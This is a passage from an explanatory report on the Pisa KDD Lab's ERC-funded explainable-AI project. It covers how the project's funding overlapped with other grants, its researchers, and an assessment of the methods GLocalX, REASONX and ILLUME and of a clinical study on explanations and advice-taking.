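The laboratory always had other sources of money for research on explanation besides the XAI grant. XAI partly funded the three doctoral posts in KDD Lab's 2021 call, *Apply to PhD-AI.it "AI & Society" @ Pisa*, together with two European "networks of excellence", which linked AI researchers in many countries. TAILOR (grant no. 952215) covered trustworthy AI that combines learning, optimisation and reasoning, and Humane AI Net (no. 952026) covered human-centred AI. The call does not show which projects funded which post.

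The same people also led work under the different grants. Giannotti was principal investigator of TAILOR's line on trustworthy AI, and Pedreschi led the line on social AI in Humane AI Net. The ERC allows this, since ERCEA requires Advanced Grant holders to spend at least 30% of their working time on the project and leaves the rest free for other work.

Riccardo Guidotti, a younger member of the group and first author of the 2018 survey and of the LORE paper, later won his own funding from the Fondo Italiano per la Scienza, an Italian state fund for basic research. He leads the resulting project, MIMOSA (Mining Interpretable Models explOiting Sophisticated Algorithms), at the University of Pisa. MIMOSA's *People* page lists 11 members, including an external collaborator. Four of them, Guidotti, Anna Monreale, Mattia Setzu and Francesco Spinnato, also appear in Giannotti's February 2023 list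 of XAI collaborators. As its full name indicates, MIMOSA is about models that people can read directly, which is closer to what Rudin had demanded than the post-hoc methods at the centre of the XAI project.

This overlap makes it difficult to say what the ERC's €2.5 million paid for. One example is ILLUME, a method that builds one imitation of a black box and draws several kinds of explanation from it. *Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025), the paper on ILLUME, lists four sources of partial support: the XAI grant, MIMOSA, and two projects that received money from NextGenerationEU, the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Those two are FAIR, an Italian research programme on AI, and SoBigData.it, the Italian part of the infrastructure that Giannotti had coordinated.

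The acknowledgement does not divide the costs among the four programmes. CORDIS's description of the follow-on grant calls ILLUME "a key outcome" of the XAI project. That is reasonable, since Giannotti and Pedreschi are two of ILLUME's four authors and the work continues a line of research from earlier in the project. But Italian and EU recovery money also paid for part of it, and ILLUME could equally be called a result of each of the other three programmes.

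The same caution applies to totals. According to CORDIS's final report, the project produced about 150 publications. Dividing €2.5 million by 150 gives less than €17,000 per publication, but this figure means little if many of the papers had several funders. It also excludes any permanent staff salaries that institutions paid from other funds.

### The Proof of Concept grant

In the ERC's 2025 call, the group won a second grant, a Proof of Concept grant (no. 101286379), to develop ILLUME further. These grants help researchers who already have an ERC grant turn a result into something others can use. Each pays a fixed €150,000, which is 6% of the XAI budget.

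The first of the plan's two parts is to test ILLUME on problems in pharmacology and cancer research, together with biomedical scientists. According to the funded objective, an explanation in such fields is often worth more than a prediction. If researchers can see which features a model relies on to predict which tumours will respond to a drug, they have a hypothesis to test in the laboratory as well as a prediction. The hypothesis may still be wrong, because ILLUME explains the model's behaviour, and the model may have learned an association that has no biological cause.

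The second part is to make the method easier to use. ILLUME was designed for tables with meaningful columns, and Piaggesi and colleagues tested it on datasets with at most 71 features. Genetic and protein data can have many thousands. The group wants to extend the software to such data, as well as to time series and images. It also wants to add a graphical interface and training materials so that scientists can use the software on their own, and plans to adapt a conversational interface from the XAI project that would let users ask for explanations in ordinary language.

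The kick-off meeting was set for 21 May 2026 at SNS. The programme, Scuola Normale Superiore's *(X)AI4Science* (2026), again involved all three institutions of the original grant. Giannotti was to open the meeting, and Pedreschi was to chair a lecture by Ross King of Cambridge and Chalmers on the automation of science. Roberto Trasarti of ISTI-CNR, who now coordinates SoBigData, was to discuss European funding for AI in science with Giannotti. Martino Ciaperoni and Margherita Lalli of SNS and Simone Piaggesi of the University of Pisa were to present the new project. Guidotti was then to lead a panel of six researchers from biology, chemistry, mathematics, bioinformatics, physics and child neurology.

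## The people and how they divided the research

Riccardo Guidotti wrote or co-wrote more of the XAI project's papers than anyone else, including Giannotti. His name is on 41 of the 75 entries in KDD Lab's publication list on CORDIS, which has none later than 2024. The list is incomplete and doesn't show how much each person did, but it is a fair guide to who worked on what.

| Researcher | Institution | Papers (of 75) | Main subjects |
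|---|---|---|---|
| Riccardo Guidotti | University of Pisa | 41 | Counterfactuals, images, time series, testing of explanation methods |
| Fosca Giannotti | CNR, then SNS | 23 | Medicine, privacy, global explanations |
| Anna Monreale | University of Pisa | 23 | Privacy, time series, text |
| Dino Pedreschi | University of Pisa | 20 | Medicine, images, global explanations |
| Salvatore Rinzivillo | CNR | 11 | Visual interfaces, skin lesions |
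| Salvatore Ruggieri | University of Pisa | 7 | Counterfactuals, logic, models that may decline to decide |
| Franco Turini | University of Pisa | 5 | Logical rules |

Everyone in the table except Rinzivillo had co-written the 2018 survey. The researchers who joined them mostly worked on one subject each. Cecilia Panigutti, of SNS and the University of Pisa, worked on medical records, and Andrea Beretta, of CNR, studied how people respond to explanations. Mattia Setzu, a doctoral student at the University of Pisa, merged local rules into global ones. Francesca Naretto measured privacy risks, including those that explanations create. Laura State, of the University of Pisa and SNS, built a tool for questioning explanations. Francesco Bodria and later Simone Piaggesi, of the University of Pisa, worked on latent spaces, which are sets of new features that a program computes from the original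 ones.

### The five research activities

In its final report, KDD Lab divides the project into five research activities. It doesn't assign people to them, so the last column here matches people to activities based on the subjects of their papers.

| Activity | Aim | Main researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms | Local explanations, their generalisation into global ones, and models that are transparent by design | Guidotti, Monreale, Setzu, Bodria, Piaggesi |
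| 2. Languages | Explanations as logical rules, with a statistical and causal meaning | State, Ruggieri, Turini |
| 3. Watchdog platform | Sharing of test data and explanation software | Bodria, Naretto, Guidotti, Rinzivillo |
| 4. Case studies | Trials of explanations in real fields, some with users | Panigutti, Andrea Beretta, Rinzivillo |
| 5. Ethics and law | Privacy, fairness and legal requirements | Naretto, Monreale, Ruggieri |

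Giannotti and Pedreschi published in most of these areas, but the areas did not get equal attention. The funded objective included causal explanations, yet only two of the 75 titles mention causes. The watchdog platform's purpose also narrowed. In June 2018 Pedreschi and colleagues wanted it to collect records of automated decisions from the public, but the platform described in the final report lets researchers compare methods. It runs on XAI-Lib, the laboratory's own software library.

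### Doctoral posts

Giannotti began recruiting before the project started. KDD Lab's *2 Data Science PhD positions on Explainable AI* invited applications until 29 August 2019 for two three-year posts at about €25,000 gross a year. The successful candidates would join a data science doctoral programme run jointly by SNS, the University of Pisa, CNR, the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna and the Scuola IMT Lucca. The two salaries come to about €150,000 over three years. If SNS paid them, they took some 70% of its original share of the grant.

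Two years later KDD Lab recruited through Italy's new national doctorate in AI. It funded three of the 43 posts in the "AI & Society" branch, partly from the XAI grant. Two were with Giannotti at CNR, one on explanation as an exchange between a person and a machine, and the other on designing systems that respect privacy, fairness and other values. The third, with Pedreschi at the university, was on AI that supports human decisions in fields such as healthcare and justice.

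According to the final report, 14 people wrote doctoral theses on explainable AI during the project. At most five of them held these posts, so at least nine were recruited through other calls or funded from other sources.

### GLocalX: from many rules to a few

The 2018 plan was to merge explanations of single decisions into an account of the whole model. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) turned this plan into a working method. Setzu, the lead author, worked at the University of Pisa with Guidotti, Monreale, Turini and Pedreschi, while Giannotti was still at ISTI-CNR.

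GLocalX begins with one rule from LORE, the group's 2018 method, for each decision, and treats each rule as a set of its own. It then works as follows:

1. Find the two most similar sets of rules.
2. Merge them, broadening rules that agree and narrowing rules that conflict.
3. Keep the merged set if it improves the balance between fidelity and the length of the rules. Otherwise try the next pair.
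4. Repeat until no merger helps, then discard the least faithful rules.

Two sets are similar if they apply to the same people:

similarity = people covered by both sets / people covered by at least one

If one set covers 40 people, the other covers 30, and 20 people are in both, the similarity is 20 / 50 = 0.4. The wording of the rules doesn't directly affect the result.

GLocalX broadens two rules by keeping only the conditions they share, in their looser form. For example, if one rule denies loans to office clerks aged 50 or over and another denies loans to everyone aged 40 or over, the result is "aged 40 or over: deny".

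Narrowing is cruder. Suppose one rule refuses people aged 25 or over who want at least €10,000, and a less faithful rule accepts people aged 20 or over who want more than €8,000. GLocalX keeps the first rule unchanged and restricts the second to ages 20 to 25 and amounts from €8,000 to €10,000. This removes the conflict, but the second rule no longer covers a 30-year-old who wants €9,000, and neither does the first. GLocalX gives people whom no rule covers the most common outcome by default.

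The method nevertheless produced very short explanations. Setzu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary decision tree trained to imitate the black box, and with simply putting all the LORE rules together:

| Data and black box | GLocalX | Decision tree | All LORE rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, neural network | 91.2% (5 rules) | 91.7% (1,068) | 88.0% (6,838) |
| COMPAS, random forest | 87.0% (6) | 90.6% (452) | 65.8% (1,515) |
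| Italian tax fraud, random forest | 85.4% (26) | 85.3% (976) | 79.4% (2,013) |

The percentages measure fidelity to the black box. On the COMPAS data, GLocalX scored less than four points below the tree and used six rules instead of 452. The tax data came from the Italian Ministry of Economics, so the paper also covered fraud detection, one of the two fields named for case studies in the funded objective.

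Setzu and colleagues also suggested that GLocalX's rules could replace the black box, but their evidence for this is weaker. In one of their tables, the black boxes are about 86% accurate on the census data and a decision tree is 81% accurate. Another table gives the black boxes 80%, a tree 95% and GLocalX 79%, the lowest figure in that table.

The paper prints the six rules for one COMPAS model, but their labels seem to be swapped. One rule predicts that people with fewer than two earlier offences will reoffend, although the text gives the reoffending group an average of almost ten. A reader can spot such a mistake in six rules but would find it hard in 1,515. None of the six mentions race, but African-Americans made up 70% of the defendants whom the rules classed as likely to reoffend and 50% of the others. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini had looked for this kind of indirect pattern in loan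 records.

### REASONX: questioning an explanation

A rejected applicant might get advice from LORE to change jobs or grow older, and had no way to rule out such advice. State, Ruggieri and Turini built REASONX ("reason to explain") so that users could add their own conditions.

The tool needs a decision tree, which may be the model itself or an imitation of a black box. It turns every path through the tree into a list of linear conditions, such as "income at least 60,000", and stores the list as a fact in Prolog, a logic programming language. It adds the user's wishes as further conditions of the same kind. Constraint logic programming, which combines logical rules with the solving of equations and inequalities, then finds the cases that satisfy all the conditions. If the user wants the smallest change, the program also minimises the distance from the original case.

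In *Reason to explain*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2023) tried this on census data, treating a prediction of high income as approval for credit. The tree rejected a 19-year-old because of age, education and a capital gain of no more than 5,119. Asked for alternatives with a confidence of at least 80%, REASONX returned two rules for approval. One required a capital gain between 5,119 and 5,316.5, and the other a gain above 7,055.5 and an age over 20. When the user required age to stay the same, only the first rule remained. A gain of 6,000 satisfies neither rule. No bank would choose such a policy, so the gap between the two ranges probably comes from how the tree fitted its training data.

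Users can also leave feature values unspecified. The paper opens with an invented conversation in which an applicant aged 35 learns that being ten years older would help. The applicant then asks about everyone aged 35 or under with the same profile, learns that the model always rejects them, and begins to suspect age discrimination. LORE's counterfactuals could have raised that suspicion, but LORE could not have tested it on a whole group because it explains one case at a time.

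Users of the 2023 version of REASONX had to write their questions as Python commands, and State and colleagues left a natural-language layer for later. They acknowledged that they had not thoroughly evaluated REASONX and that the smallest change is not always the easiest for a person to make. In their examples, the decision tree was itself the model being explained. If the tree imitated a black box instead, the answers would be only as good as the imitation.

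The CORDIS list of XAI papers is only a loose guide to which work the grant funded. In the REASONX paper, State and colleagues thanked both the XAI grant and NoBIAS, a European project under the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme. In a companion paper on the logic, *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2023) thanked NoBIAS and the Italian programme FAIR, but not the XAI grant. CORDIS lists both papers under XAI.

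### Explanations for nurses and doctors

Most of the group's experiments compared one program with another, but *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta, Giannotti and Pedreschi, 2022) tested whether explanations change what health workers do. The paper received an honourable mention at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers.

Participants, who took part online, each read a patient's medical history and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw an AI system's prediction and estimated again. Everyone did this twice, with two similar patients. One version of the system gave only its prediction. The other also marked the past conditions that had influenced the prediction and showed missing conditions that would have changed it. Panigutti and colleagues randomized the order.

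Their main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |AI's prediction − first estimate|

The AI's prediction was always 100, meaning a heart attack. A nurse who began at 40% and moved to 58% therefore has a weight of 18 / 60 = 0.3. The formula doesn't account for direction, so a nurse who moved from 40% down to 22% would get the same weight.

Thirty-one people took part, and the researchers analysed the answers of 28: 20 nurses, five doctors and three others. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). The median of 0 means that at least half of the participants did not change their estimate when the system gave no explanation.

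The explanation did not significantly change the participants' confidence in their estimates, their stated trust in the system or their intention to use it. Many had asked for an explanation but disliked the one they got. A 24-year-old doctor said it made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process". A nurse thought it could support nurses who want to keep a patient in hospital when the doctors favour discharge.

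People thus followed the explained advice more without saying they trusted it more. Panigutti and colleagues raised the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Their study could not test for it, because they had chosen only patients for whom the AI was right. A good explanation should make people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a later study by other researchers, had 85 doctors and medical students examine chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. It found that explanations in words led to overreliance.

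The final report describes a validation with more than 200 health professionals and links it to the CHI paper, which had 31 participants. The CHI result comes from 28 people, most of them nurses, who each saw only two patients. The report's larger number may combine several studies. In 2023 Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues published a follow-up with Rinzivillo and others, *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, which used feedback from health workers to redesign the interface.

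### ILLUME: one model, individual explanations

LORE trains a new decision tree for every decision it explains, which is slow and gives somewhat different results from run to run. A single model that imitates the black box for all cases avoids both problems but is often too simple. ILLUME, by Piaggesi, Guidotti, Giannotti and Pedreschi, is meant to combine the benefits of both. According to the final report, it grew out of Bodria's doctoral thesis, which used one linear formula to compute new features for all cases, whereas ILLUME uses a different formula for each case.

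A neural network looks at a case x and produces a table of weights W for it. Multiplying the two gives the new features, z = Wx. The researchers train the network so that cases with similar features and similar decisions end up close together, and so that similar cases get similar weights. They then fit one simple model, such as a logistic regression or a decision tree, to the new features of all the cases. Since each new feature is a weighted sum of the original ones, they can translate the simple model back into terms that a user knows. For a logistic regression, the importance of original feature j is:

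importance of j = β₁W₁ⱼ + β₂W₂ⱼ + …

The β values are the same for everyone, while the W values are specific to each case. Suppose β₁ is 2 and β₂ is −1. If income has weights of 0.5 and 0.1 for one applicant, its importance is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it has weights of 0.1 and 0.4 for another, its importance is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Income counts in favour of the first applicant and against the second, although both explanations come from the same model.

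Piaggesi and colleagues tested ILLUME on 18 public datasets. They measured robustness (how similar the explanations of similar cases are) and faithfulness (whether similar predictions get similar explanations). Higher scores are better for both. SHAP is a widely used method that applies game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features.

| Type of explanation | Method | Robustness | Faithfulness |
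|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | ILLUME | 0.953 | 0.641 |
| Feature importance | LIME | 0.917 | 0.141 |
| Feature importance | SHAP | 0.370 | 0.645 |
| Rules | ILLUME | 0.495 | 0.645 |
| Rules | One linear formula for all cases | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Rules | LORE | 0.180 | 0.538 |
| Rules | Anchor | 0.188 | 0.567 |

ILLUME clearly beat LORE, the laboratory's earlier method. It was also the only method for feature importance that did well on both measures, though its two scores come from versions with different settings. For rules, the simpler approach with one formula was more robust.

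The researchers ran a stricter test on artificial black boxes whose logic they knew, so they could compare each explanation with the correct one. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, ILLUME's feature importance scored 0.588 with four relevant features, against 0.420 for LIME and 0.303 for SHAP. With 16 relevant features and 48 irrelevant ones, ILLUME's score fell to 0.077, and no other method did much better. This is a concern because the group now wants to apply ILLUME to genetic data, where most features may be irrelevant to any one question.

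When ILLUME's simple model disagrees with the black box, ILLUME uses the explanation of the nearest case that received the same decision and on which the two models agree. Piaggesi and colleagues call this "perfect fidelity", but the user receives an explanation generated for a different case.

### What the final report counts

KDD Lab reports about 150 publications, 72 of them open access, along with the 14 theses, 26 workshops, three conferences, seven tutorials and more than 42 keynote talks. It estimates the scientific audience at more than 30,000 people. Giannotti also started a course on explainable AI at SNS. Fifteen teams took part in a hackathon in 2024.

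These figures show a busy group that trained many researchers. They give little indication of whether a bank, hospital or court has used the explanations, and the report names no organisation that has. The report also mentions more than 7,000 citations for the survey of black-box explanation methods. That is good evidence that the survey influenced other scientists, but it came out in 2018, before the grant began.

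The number of publications is also a loose measure of research on explanation. The CORDIS list includes papers on trade between Dutch industries, the causes of pancreatic cancer, the effect of drivers' routes on urban emissions, and peace as seen through world news. Giannotti co-wrote the paper on peace, Pedreschi the one on emissions, and Monreale the one on cancer. These three subjects are closer to the laboratory's older work on mining large datasets than to explaining black boxes. Nobody from the original group co-wrote the paper on Dutch trade.
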